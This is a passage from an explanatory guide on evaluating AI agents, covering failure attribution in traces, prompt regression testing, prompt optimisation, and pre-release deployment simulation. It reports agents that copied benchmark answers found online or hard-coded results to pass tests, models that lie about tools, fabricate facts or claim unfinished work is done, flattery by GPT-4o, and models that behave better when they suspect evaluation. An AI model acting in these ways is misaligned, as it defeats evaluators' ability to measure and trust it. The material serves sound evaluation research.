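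*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) later studied a much larger group, using 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. It included only models that had not changed between May 2023 and August 2024. The share of votes that called both answers bad averaged 17.1% over the whole period, and for the same pairs of models it rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Individual voters became harsher too, so the rise did not come only from new people joining. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed flat.

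The shop's staff grade refunds against a written policy, so their standards may drift less than those of members of the public voting on chat answers. But if the share of traces the staff approve falls between January and June, they may have become stricter, and the agent may not have got worse. The team can check by mixing some traces approved in January into the June batch and seeing whether the staff still approve them.

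### Can a model find the responsible step?

Reading traces is slow. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), three experts examined 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems, most of them answering questions from the GAIA benchmark. For each run, the experts identified the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success, and the agent that made it. This took a total of 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per run, and they were unsure of 15 to 30% of their labels.

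The researchers then tested whether GPT-4o could do the same. When it received the whole log at once, it named the right agent in 53.5% of cases. When it read the log one step at a time, it found the right step more often, but only in 14.2% of cases. Picking a step at random would have been right in about 12%. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, GPT-4o almost never found the right step.

These results are more useful for narrowing a search or counting failures than for explaining a single run. Given the whole log, GPT-4o picked a step within five steps of the right one in 43% of the 58 runs of one carefully designed system. Every method also correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures in that system.

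Chen, Wang and colleagues tested models on 220 failed runs of three systems and gave them the complete inputs as well. An agent that could search the trace identified the responsible component in 65.9% of runs and the responsible step in 30.3%. Without the inputs and the description of the system, it found the step in only 17%. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current models may do better.

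Some of the remaining errors may reflect real ambiguity. The human experts' initial agreement in that study was 0.72 on the component and 0.64 on the step, on a measure that, like kappa, corrects for chance. The right answer also depends on how a study defines the cause of a failure. Chen, Wang and colleagues look for the point at which failure became inevitable. If the shop had a second agent to check refunds, and that agent approved the toaster refund, they would blame the second agent for missing the mistake. Zhang and colleagues would blame the earlier misreading of the date, though the shop would probably want to fix both problems.

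Several studies from 2026 report much higher scores. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) first chooses the responsible step and then diagnoses the error from that step alone. Its combined accuracy was 77%, compared with 69% when the diagnosis used the whole trace. But the benchmark it used, Who&When Pro, consists of runs in which researchers had inserted an error, and *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found cues in it that reveal the answer. A program could match or beat GPT-4.1 without comparing any step with another. Always guessing the last step also scores well if the error is usually there, so *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) proposes reporting how far a method improves on such guesses.

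A team can read fewer traces by having several models examine each one first. In *ReCast* (2026), three models looked for the cause of each of 1,496 failures. All three agreed on 51% and two agreed on another 23%, and people reviewed the remaining 26%. Different models can make the same mistake, so their agreement doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Human reviewers also miss failures. For *MASIF* (2026), two people checked 45 traces that a model had already annotated and found 21 more failures, but only five of these were found by both.

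Another approach gives the model less to judge. Huo and colleagues describe AgentRx, which first has a model write conditions that a correct run should meet. AgentRx then checks every step against those conditions and passes the results to another model, which makes the diagnosis. In the toaster example, one condition might be that any date in the agent's reasoning matches the order database.

### What the Holistic Agent Leaderboard found in its traces

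Traces can also show that a score is wrong. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks, for a total of 21,730 runs costing about $40,000. They then examined 1,634 traces from three of the benchmarks with Docent, a tool that uses language models to search traces for behaviour the user describes.

Traces show that some successes were not genuine. In eight cases on AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, agents found the benchmark's answers online, on Hugging Face or in a research paper. On the two scientific benchmarks, some agents wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests. By analysing traces, the researchers also discovered the leaked examples that led them to withdraw one agent's tau-bench results after they had paid for the runs.

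Some failures, however, were weak evidence about the agent's ability. In roughly 40% of failed tasks, the agent had run into an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file. Agents on AssistantBench are also told not to guess, and Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes withheld a correct answer because it wasn't sure it had enough information.

Failures with the same score can differ greatly in how much harm they would do. A web benchmark gives zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a user's credit card details. Researchers found agents booking flights with the wrong card, which would be a serious problem for a real airline.

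Kapoor and colleagues hand-checked a sample of the traces that Docent flagged. This shows how often Docent raised false alarms, but not how many cases it missed, so agents may have found the answers in more than eight cases.

The traces also showed that agents that checked their results were between 13% and 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark. This doesn't prove that telling an agent to check its work would help, because agents may find it easier to check their results on tasks they were going to solve anyway.

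### Replaying a run from a chosen step

A team can replay part of the run with something changed to find out what would have happened. In the toaster case, it would restore the conversation and the database as they were before step 2, change the lookup result to "5 April 2026", and let the agent continue.

The team should replay the step many times with each date, because a single refusal could be due to chance. If the agent pays in 18 of 20 replays with the old date and 1 of 20 with the new one, the ambiguous date almost certainly caused the refund.

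Replays can also test whether an agent's recorded reasoning led to its action. The model's note that the toaster arrived 11 days ago seems to explain the refund, but the note is also model output and may not reflect what led to the payment. In the study by Cemri and colleagues, mismatches between an agent's reasoning and its action made up about 14% of failures. Reasoning that fits the action but did not cause it is harder to detect, because the trace looks normal. If the team changes the date in a replay and the agent still pays but gives a different reason, the date probably did not decide the refund.

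So far, replays have improved automated diagnosis only slightly. When Chen, Wang and colleagues let their agent rerun the steps it suspected, its accuracy in finding the step that caused the failure rose from 30.3% to 33.3%. They mostly replayed single steps and expect systematic experiments to help more. The survey *Agent System Operations* (2026) describes another method, which compares failed runs with successful ones to find actions that are more common in the failures.

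A replay also only approximates the original run. If the agent now refuses the refund, the customer's real replies no longer fit, and a simulated customer may give up sooner or argue longer than she would have. Web pages may have changed since the first run, and the provider may now serve a different model under the same name. The team also has to connect the agent to a copy of the payment system, because otherwise any replay that repeats the mistake will refund the toaster again.

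## How do you change a prompt without breaking something else?

Traces may show that the shop's agent refused the customer who had been in hospital because its system prompt didn't mention illness. Adding a sentence about illness takes a minute, much less time than finding out what else the sentence changes.

### Why the effects of an edit spread

A programmer can change one condition in the shop's refund function without changing the others. A system prompt has no such separate parts, because the model uses the whole prompt to compute each token. So a sentence about illness is still part of the input when a healthy customer writes about a cracked kettle.

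Headings don't stop an edit to one part of a prompt from affecting another, because the model processes them as more text. In *Instruction Bleed*, Lin and Liu (2026) tested an agent that rates how well a CV matches a job on a scale from 1 to 5. When they added one irrelevant entry to a list of categories in the agent's shared rules, the average rating rose by 0.17 (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.31), but no recommendation changed. Adding 200 lines about judging recipes had no detectable effect, and neither did changing the layout. The study shows that an edit can affect scores it was not meant to change, but it covers only one agent and 12 job descriptions and doesn't show how often this happens.

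Even an instruction that the model already follows can make it fail a task it would otherwise solve. In *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) took tasks that a model had solved and turned features of its answers, such as their length or method, into five added instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best of the 21 models tested, but it solved only 91.4% of the same tasks again with the instructions added. Part of the loss comes from the longer text. When they made maths problems equally long without adding instructions, six smaller models solved 93% to 98% of them again, compared with 87% to 91% with the instructions.

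### One careful revision

Suppose the shop's managers decide that staff should handle late claims from customers who were ill. The team first turns the failure into a test. A customer writes 34 days after delivery and explains that she was in hospital, and the agent should pass her to a member of staff. The team runs the test 20 times with the old prompt to confirm that the agent usually fails. It also writes two similar cases in which illness should make no difference.

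Then the team makes one change. If it also rewrote a tool description, it would not know which edit had caused a new result. Its first attempt is "Be understanding with customers who have been ill, and involve a colleague where appropriate." The second is "If a customer claims more than 30 days after delivery because of illness, pass the case to staff." The results might look like this:

| Case | Correct result | Old prompt | First wording | Second wording |
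|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 days, customer was in hospital | Pass to staff | 2 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 34 days, customer forgot to write | Refuse | 20 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| 12 days, customer mentions a cold | Refund | 19 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Both wordings fix the original failure, but the first makes the agent hesitate over customers it used to handle correctly. A team that tested only the hospital case could not detect this difference.

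Next, the team runs the regression suite several times with each version of the prompt. Small drops take far more runs to detect than large ones. The team should also list the tasks whose results changed, because the total can hide most of the changes. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) tested revised prompts on 393 exam questions. With GPT-4o-mini, the revisions fixed 31 answers and broke 23, for a net gain of eight. Some results also change by chance, so the team should run the old prompt twice and count how many results differ between the two runs. It can then read the traces of the tasks that got worse.

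The team can also remove single lines from the prompt and rerun the tests, a method researchers call ablation. If the results stay the same without a line, it may be unnecessary. If the results improve, the line was probably harmful.

Grok's developers used this method in July 2025, after the chatbot had begun posting offensive replies on the social network X. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, an update had brought back old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. Willison (2025) quotes the developers' explanation, in which they blame three lines. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending people. Another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, which seems harmless but could produce hateful replies to hateful posts.

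Ablating a 40-line prompt one line at a time takes 20,000 runs if each version gets five trials on each of 100 tasks, and the results can still mislead. If none of the lines mattered, about two would appear to matter at the usual 5% significance threshold. Two lines that give the same instruction can both seem useless, because each still works when the other is removed. And if a line prevents a failure that would otherwise occur once in 1,000 runs, there is a 90% chance that the failure won't appear in 100 runs without that line.

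If the second wording passes all these checks, the team releases it to a small share of customers first.

### Repairs outside the system prompt

Some failures are better repaired in the tool. If the agent keeps giving the order-lookup tool a parcel's tracking number, the team can say in the tool's description that it needs the four-digit order number. This keeps the instruction with the tool, where developers will find it if the tool changes. The edit can still affect the agent's other behaviour, because the harness sends tool descriptions to the model along with everything else. It therefore needs the same tests as any other prompt change. The team could also make the tool reject tracking numbers with a message that explains the mistake, so that the agent can correct it.

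A rule belongs in code if it must hold every time and code can check it, like the shop's $100 limit. Code cannot check whether a customer was really ill, but it can require a staff approval number for any refund after day 30. A badly worded sentence about illness in the prompt might then annoy customers and waste staff time, but the agent could not issue a late refund without staff approval.

### Searching too little and too much

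Editing a prompt to fix one fault can cause the opposite fault, so Anthropic tested Claude's web search both on questions that need a search and on questions Claude can answer from memory.

In an invented example, a team tells its assistant to search more readily and tests it on 50 questions of each kind:

| Correct behaviour | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Search the web | 40 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
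| Answer from memory | 48 of 50 | 30 of 50 |

If the suite contained only questions that need a search, the score would rise from 80% to 98%. When it also includes questions that don't need one, the score falls from 88% to 79%. If only one in ten real questions needs a search, the share of users' questions handled correctly falls from about 94% to 64%. The team therefore needs to report the two results separately and know roughly how common each kind of question is in real use.

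Anthropic continues to add questions to its search tests as new problems appear.

### Claude Code in March and April 2026

Three changes to Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programming, show how hard such faults can be to find, even for a company that builds its own models. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives the dates:

| Change | Period | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
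| Medium instead of high reasoning effort by default | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Word limits in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Reasoning effort controls how long the model thinks before it acts. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that Claude Code seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly less intelligent results but was much faster on most tasks, so the company made it the default. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see, but most people left it at medium, and the company reversed its decision on 7 April.

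The second change was meant to save money for users who returned to a session after more than an hour. Anthropic normally caches recently processed text, which makes the next request cheaper, but by then the cached text has expired. Claude Code was supposed to delete the old reasoning once, so it had less text to resend. Because of a bug, it kept deleting earlier reasoning on every later turn. The model kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier edits and tool calls, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. Each deletion also meant the cached text could not be reused, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner.

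The third change was an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic added it because Opus 4.7 wrote more than its predecessor. Anthropic tested the instruction for several weeks, saw no regressions and released it with Opus 4.7 on 16 April. While investigating the complaints, it removed lines from the system prompt one by one and ran a wider range of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

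Users saw what looked like a general, inconsistent decline. The changes affected different groups at different times, and two of them overlapped for almost two weeks. When Anthropic began investigating in early March, it struggled to distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback. At first, neither its tests nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems.

The reasoning was deleted by an ordinary software bug, in which code that should have run once ran repeatedly. The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test and internal use. It appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to reproduce, and one of them hid it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause. A conventional test could have caught the bug without a real model by simulating an idle hour,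 sending two more messages and checking what reasoning the harness still included. At least one user often returned to idle sessions: Willison (2026) had 11 of them open and estimated that he spent more time in old sessions than in new ones.

In the other two cases, the code did what its developers intended, but the agent behaved worse. By Anthropic's own account, its tests showed a slight loss at medium effort, and the company misjudged how much that loss mattered to users. This contradicts InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, which states that Anthropic's tests and internal use caught none of the three problems. Anthropic's first set of tests for the word limits was too narrow.

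The reason the word limits hurt performance is less certain. Anthropic says that Opus 4.7's longer output makes it smarter on hard problems, so the instruction may have removed text that helped the model work. Qi and colleagues also found that length limits did the most harm, on average, to the 15 smaller models they compared, out of five kinds of added instruction. But Anthropic says the limits hurt performance in combination with other prompt changes, and it doesn't say how many tests it ran or how much their scores normally vary.

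Users' own records also showed a change in behaviour. InfoQ describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 session files, which found that Claude had become more likely to start editing before researching the problem. The audit could not show whether any one of the three causes was responsible.

Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and continues to test the effect of single lines. It has built tools for reviewing prompt changes and tells developers to limit any change meant for one model to that model. It will also give changes that might make the agent less capable a longer trial period and release them gradually. To catch ordinary bugs, it will have more of its staff use the public version and give its automated code reviewer more of the surrounding code. In a later check, Opus 4.7 found the deletion bug when given that code,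 but Opus 4.6 did not.

### Letting a model rewrite the prompt

Revising a prompt by hand is slow, and several methods automate it. One of the best known is GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, which Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) introduced in *GEPA*. It leaves the model's weights alone and changes only the prompts:

1. The team supplies a starting prompt, a grader and a set of tasks. GEPA uses some tasks for feedback and keeps the others for comparing prompts.
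2. GEPA chooses a prompt from its collection and runs the agent on a few feedback tasks. It records the traces, the scores and any written comments from the grader, such as an error message.
3. A language model reads these records, works out what went wrong and rewrites the prompt.
4. GEPA runs the new prompt on the same few tasks. If the score has improved, the prompt joins the collection and GEPA tests it on all the comparison tasks.
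5. GEPA repeats this until it has used up its budget of runs, then returns the prompt with the best average on the comparison tasks.

In step 2, GEPA picks at random among the prompts that lead on at least one task, favouring those that lead on more tasks and leaving out any that another prompt makes redundant. This keeps prompts with different strengths, since one may be best for late claims and another for orders with several items. On four benchmarks, this method raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always developing the prompt with the best average.

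Across six benchmarks, GEPA raised the average score of GPT-4.1 Mini from 53.0% to 65.2%, and that of the small open model Qwen3 8B from 45.2% to 54.9%. GRPO, a training method that changes the weights, raised Qwen3 8B's average to 48.9% with 24,000 runs per benchmark, while GEPA used about 3,900 on average. GRPO did better than GEPA on competition mathematics, with 38% against 32%.

The written comments seem to matter a great deal. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) used GEPA on an agent that writes reports with citations. GEPA normally received comments from the grader on whether a link had failed, a page was off topic or a source did not support the claim. When the researchers replaced these comments with a single score, the optimised prompts did slightly worse on new tasks than the original. They ran each version only twice,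 but the result makes sense because a score alone gives the rewriting model little information about what to change.

Agrawal and colleagues also reversed GEPA's goal, using it to search for irrelevant additions that lowered the score. It found a prompt with trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins that cut GPT-5 Mini's score on a mathematics test from 76% to 10%. The model mostly ended its replies with the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of a number. Because the search was for harmful text, the result is weak evidence about typical edits, but it shows how badly a harmless-looking edit can interact with the rest of a prompt.

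### Fitting the test suite

A prompt optimiser can raise a test score without improving the agent much. Lumer and colleagues gave the optimiser GEPA 24 tasks for feedback and another 24 for choosing the best prompt. They then tested the chosen prompt on 500 tasks about topics that appeared in neither set. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score rose by 0.202 on the tasks used for choosing and by 0.079 on the new topics. Scores rose on 287 of the 500 new tasks and fell on 147.

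The researchers think the winning prompt's score was more likely inflated by choosing the winner on its score in only 24 tasks than by the answers to feedback questions that made up nearly half of the prompt. They found that those answers didn't help. The gain on the questions GEPA had learned from was 0.090, about the same as on new topics.

Suppose a team has seven prompts that each succeed 70% of the time. If it tries each one on 24 tasks and the results are independent, the highest of the seven scores will be about 82% on average. The team would report a 12-point gain even though the prompts are equally good.

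People who edit prompts by hand face the same problem, since they keep whichever version scores best. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) compared two prompts that each solved 16 of 24 development tasks. On 120 new tasks, their scores differed by more than eight points.

To avoid this, the shop could divide its tasks into three sets, using one to find and repair failures, a second to choose between prompts and a third only to measure the final choice. Different wordings of the same complaint should stay in the same set, or the final test will include cases already used to revise or choose the prompt. If the team keeps revising the prompt after seeing the third set's results, that set no longer measures performance on new tasks, and the team needs fresh ones. The distortion can be large. In one experiment by Mitra and Mahmud, accuracy was 95.3% when the optimiser could see the test questions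 and 73.4% when it could not.

How well revised prompts work on new examples varies between studies. In *MAGE* (2026), prompts that GEPA had tuned on 30 examples scored 34.0%, compared with 62.4% for the original prompt, on a test of only 50 questions. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (2026) found no noticeable gap in performance between 150 medical notes used for automatic refinement and 150 that were not. Across 17 revised prompts, Mitra and Mahmud measured average gains of 7.9 points on the tasks used to choose the prompts and 5.2 on new ones.

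Held-out tasks can also be too similar to the rest. *TextReg* (2026) warns that a prompt may do well on unseen tasks from the same source but fail on harder or slightly different ones. The shop could therefore hold back all the complaints about one product line, or those from the most recent month.

Reading the optimised prompt also helps. When Lumer and colleagues deleted the memorised answers and kept the general rules, such as giving each claim its own citation, the shorter prompt kept about 57% of the gain on 100 new tasks. With so few tasks, the remaining difference could be chance. A team can use an optimiser to find useful rules and then decide which to keep.

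### When the model changes

Teams often add instructions to make up for weaknesses that a later model may not have. Martin (2026), in *Unhobbling agent harnesses*, argues that structure that suited an older Claude model can hold back a newer one. Current models also follow instructions more literally, according to the guide behind one of Anthropic's prompt-checking tools, which Vonk (2026) describes in *Claude Code now audits your instructions for old prompting habits*. As a result, an emphatic sentence that an older model half ignored may now have too much effect.

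Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reports that the company removed more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its newer models. According to Vonk's *Delete your CLAUDE.md every six months* (2026), Claude Code's creator, Boris Cherny, recommends deleting the whole prompt for each new model, using the product for real work, and restoring a line only when the model repeatedly fails without it. Upsun's *Prompts are the new legacy code* reports that the company cut about 80% of its code-review agent's prompt and removed four helper agents, and that the cost per review more than halved with no change in quality.

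Programmers can try this on their own work because they can usually undo a bad edit. The shop should try it on test customers first, and keep instructions meant to prevent rare but serious failures even if the agent seems to work without them.

Old prompts don't always need replacing when the model changes. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) describes moving a prompt written for Claude 3 Haiku to Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. Neither manual nor automatic rewriting produced a clearly better prompt than the original. Some rewritten prompts reduced errors on the team's own test by making the model say "I don't know" more often, but lowered accuracy on another test. In the GEPA experiments, prompts tuned for Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts tuned for GPT-4.1 Mini itself.

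It is therefore safest to run the old prompt on the new model before editing anything. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes how the company Tursio does this. Tursio finds the tasks that fail on the new model, revises only the prompts for those tasks, and repeats the tests until they pass. It then runs the regression suite and turns any new failures into test cases for another round. Its first migration took a couple of months, and this procedure cut the time to a couple of weeks.

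An upgrade can also break the ordinary code. *When the Model Retires* (2026) examined open-source applications that had to replace a discontinued model. In 14 of 180 manually checked migrations, the application had failed without showing an error. One program for identifying dog breeds handled the missing model by answering "Golden Retriever" every time, which no change to its prompt would have fixed.

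## How well do tests before release predict behaviour after it?

The shop's team can fix its prompt, pass every regression test and still misjudge how often the agent will fail with next week's customers. Large companies make the same mistake. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the updated model flattered users, although its test results had looked good.

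### Why tests and real use give different results

Tests leave situations out, such as the late claim from the customer who was in hospital.

Test suites also tend to contain too many difficult and hostile cases. This helps a team find faults, but it distorts the failure rate. Suppose half of the shop's tests involve customers who try to trick the agent, while only 2% of real customers do:

| | Old version | New version |
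|---|---|---|
| Failures with hostile customers | 20% | 10% |
| Failures with ordinary customers | 1% | 2% |
| Failures in the tests, half of them hostile | 10.5% | 6.0% |
| Failures in real use, 2% of it hostile | 1.4% | 2.2% |

The new version does much better in the tests but will fail more real customers. A team that knows the real mix of situations can reweight its test results to match, except for situations that are missing from the suite.

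A model may also recognise that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. A test is easy to recognise if, for example, the customer is called "Test User" and has order number 12345.

### Research benchmarks and business tasks

Many public benchmarks give agents clear instructions and have answers that code can check. Work in a company often involves vague instructions and information scattered across documents. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) kept both features in *AlphaEval*, a set of 94 tasks from seven companies that use agents in their main business, and developed the grading criteria with experts in each field.

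One study ran six models from early 2026 in four commercial agent products. The best combination, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, scored 64.41 out of 100. The same model scored 53.45 in OpenAI's Codex, so a score from one harness may be a poor guide to a product that uses another. Scores also varied by field, from 62.0 for technology research to 30.0 for human resources.

Newer models would probably score higher on AlphaEval. A low score there also doesn't prove that research benchmarks are misleading, since the business tasks may be harder. To find out, someone would have to check whether the agents that lead on research benchmarks also do best in actual use.

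In a survey accompanying AlphaEval, 63% of the 27 companies had little confidence that they could tell whether a model update improved their product, and about a quarter had no explicit criteria for judging it.

### Replaying real conversations with a new model

Instead of writing more realistic tests, OpenAI has tried using the conversations themselves. It calls the method deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

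1. Choose users' messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to the chosen message and delete the rest.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to the real product.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Add any new kinds to the list of known ones, and fix the instructions for a model grader for each. The share of replies that the grader marks is the forecast.
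5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

The team doesn't need to imagine what users will write, and difficult requests appear about as often as they do in real life. Using the same graders before and after release also makes the forecast easy to check, although neither figure will include behaviour that the graders miss.

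The researchers applied the method to the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, after removing information that could identify users. They forecast each model's behaviour from conversations with earlier models, so the four releases gave three sets of forecasts. They tracked 20 categories:

| Group | Categories |
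|---|---|
| Disallowed content (11) | Harassment, hate, extremism, graphic violence, help with violent wrongdoing, help with non-violent wrongdoing, self-harm, sexual content, sexual content involving minors, reinforcing delusions, encouraging emotional dependence |
| Misaligned behaviour and evaluation awareness (9) | Fabricating facts, lying about tools, concealing uncertainty, claiming to have finished unfinished work, claiming to work in the background, asking for needless confirmation, claiming experiences in the physical world, calculator hacking, reasoning that it is in an evaluation |

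In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do a sum while behaving as though it had searched for something.

The conversations came only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out business accounts, conversations with attached files and everything sent through the interface that developers use to build their own products. The forecasts therefore provide little evidence of how a shop's agent would behave, even if it runs on the same model.

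### How accurate were the forecasts?

The forecasts for GPT-5.4 include clear successes and failures. These are some of the rates per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
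| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple. It also predicted a large fall in calculator hacking, which would have suggested that the problem was nearly solved, but the rate rose to 21 times the forecast.

Across all three sets of forecasts, half were within a factor of 1.5 of the actual rate, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The correlation between forecast and actual rates, on a logarithmic scale, was 0.91. Some of these behaviours are a hundred times more common than others, so any forecast that correctly separates the common ones from the rare ones will have a high correlation. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for assuming that the rates would stay the same as GPT-5.2's.

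The researchers also compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing tests, which reuse real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. The prompts covered nine kinds of disallowed content, which gives 27 comparisons over the three releases. In 13 of these, the actual rate of disallowed content changed at least 1.5-fold. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12, while the existing tests did so in seven.

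Some of this advantage comes from one category, extremist content. The difficult prompts never produced any, so they predicted no change for each of the three releases, and all three predictions count as misses. Without this category, the simulation was right nine times out of ten and the difficult prompts seven. In the 14 cases where the rate changed less than 1.5-fold, the difficult prompts were right nine times and the simulation eight. The simulation did best on rates that changed a lot, but a company can't know before release which rates those will be.

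Across all 20 categories, the simulation predicted the direction of large changes 84% of the time.

Predicting the rate itself is harder. The researchers had registered in advance the hypothesis that their forecasts for GPT-5.4 would beat the assumption that every rate would stay the same. The results did not support it. For each category, they scored a forecast *p* by how surprising it made the actual count:

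−[*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)] / *N*

Here *N* is the number of replies, *K* is the number with that misbehaviour, and a lower score is better. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score across all 20 was slightly worse.

This average depends heavily on a few common behaviours. If the researchers had left out fabricated facts, the simulation would have been more accurate on average than the no-change forecast, and if they had left out lying about tools, it would have been less accurate by a much wider margin. The simulation came closer than the no-change forecast in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold. But the researchers chose these categories for that change, so the no-change forecast was certain to be wrong by at least 1.5-fold in all 11.

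The simulation also estimated rates more accurately than the difficult prompts in six of nine categories. Williams and colleagues changed parts of the analysis during the study, which weakens this comparison. They registered forecasts in March 2026, improved the simulation after GPT-5.4's release, and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before they looked at the results. They later found two mistakes in their analysis, both of which had favoured the simulation. Correcting one raised the comparison's p-value from 0.006 to 0.047, and they no longer treat the result as confirmatory.

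An automated search for new kinds of misbehaviour would have found calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1, before that model's release. This is the only case available, and the researchers ran the search only after the release. They found nothing new in about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4. If their search detects anything that occurs at least ten times, a new kind of misbehaviour is unlikely to occur in more than about three in 100,000 replies.

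### Separating the sources of error

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated conditions differ from the real product, or because people have started using the product differently. Williams and colleagues separated these two sources of error by running GPT-5.4 on two sets of conversations, one from when GPT-5.2 was in use and one from when GPT-5.4 was.

Suppose a misbehaviour occurs in 30 of every 100,000 real replies by GPT-5.4. The simulation produces a rate of 10 per 100,000 when it replays GPT-5.4's own conversations and 12 when it replays GPT-5.2's. GPT-5.4's own conversations reflect its real usage, so the threefold gap between 10 and 30 must come from the simulated conditions. The gap between 10 and 12, a factor of 1.2, comes from the change in usage. This second error raises the estimate and partly offsets the first, so the forecast of 12 is too low by a factor of 2.5.

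In the study, test conditions that didn't faithfully reproduce deployment caused most of the largest errors, including much of the error for calculator hacking. With perfect conditions, the largest remaining error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect the mismatch arose mainly because they ran the model through different software from ChatGPT's, a problem they have since fixed. This is encouraging because a company can repair its own software, unlike changes in its users.

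Rates also changed while a single model was in use, often by more than they changed from one model to the next. The researchers had sampled conversations from a long period and now think that the most recent ones might give better forecasts. They can't be sure, because OpenAI also updated its system prompts during that time. The shop would also have to choose between sampling from a long period and using only recent conversations. Last month's conversations are closest to next month's, but in November they would include no complaints about late Christmas presents.

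### Can a model tell a test from real use?

Williams and colleagues also used GPT-5.2 to check whether simulated conversations look like tests. They collected its runs on six kinds of traditional test, including coding tasks, mathematics problems and tests for scheming, then asked a separate copy of GPT-5.2 whether each run was a test or real use. For each kind, it labelled 98.9% to 100% of the runs as tests. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests.

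The cues were mostly obvious, such as an exam-style question or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations that it misclassified as tests came from students asking for help with school assignments or people trying out the model.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested while doing the task, so the researchers also searched the model's written reasoning. Alignment tests check whether a model pursues the goals its developers intend. In 1.2% to 26.8% of runs of these tests, the model wrote that it was being evaluated, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. Metagaming, which is any reasoning about how somebody might grade or monitor the model, appeared in 62% to 76% of alignment-test runs and 0.12% of real conversations. For simulated conversations, all three measures were within a factor of 2.6 of the figures for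 real ones.

These results make sense because each simulated conversation uses a real one up to the last reply. They don't show that the model would behave the same way if it did suspect a test.

### Does recognising a test change what a model does?

Several experiments suggest that a model can behave better when it suspects it is being tested. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes one in which Anthropic researchers weakened patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity that they associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned less often that it was being tested, and it misbehaved more. Weakening these patterns may also have changed something else in the model, but the result is what one would expect if suspicion had been improving its behaviour.

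The problem may be growing. In *Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety*, Aranguri and Bloom (2026) studied models whose weights anyone can download. They found that newer models say more often that they are being tested, and that this makes them look safer, according to *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3*. One such model said it was being tested about twice as often after three more weeks of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful answers.

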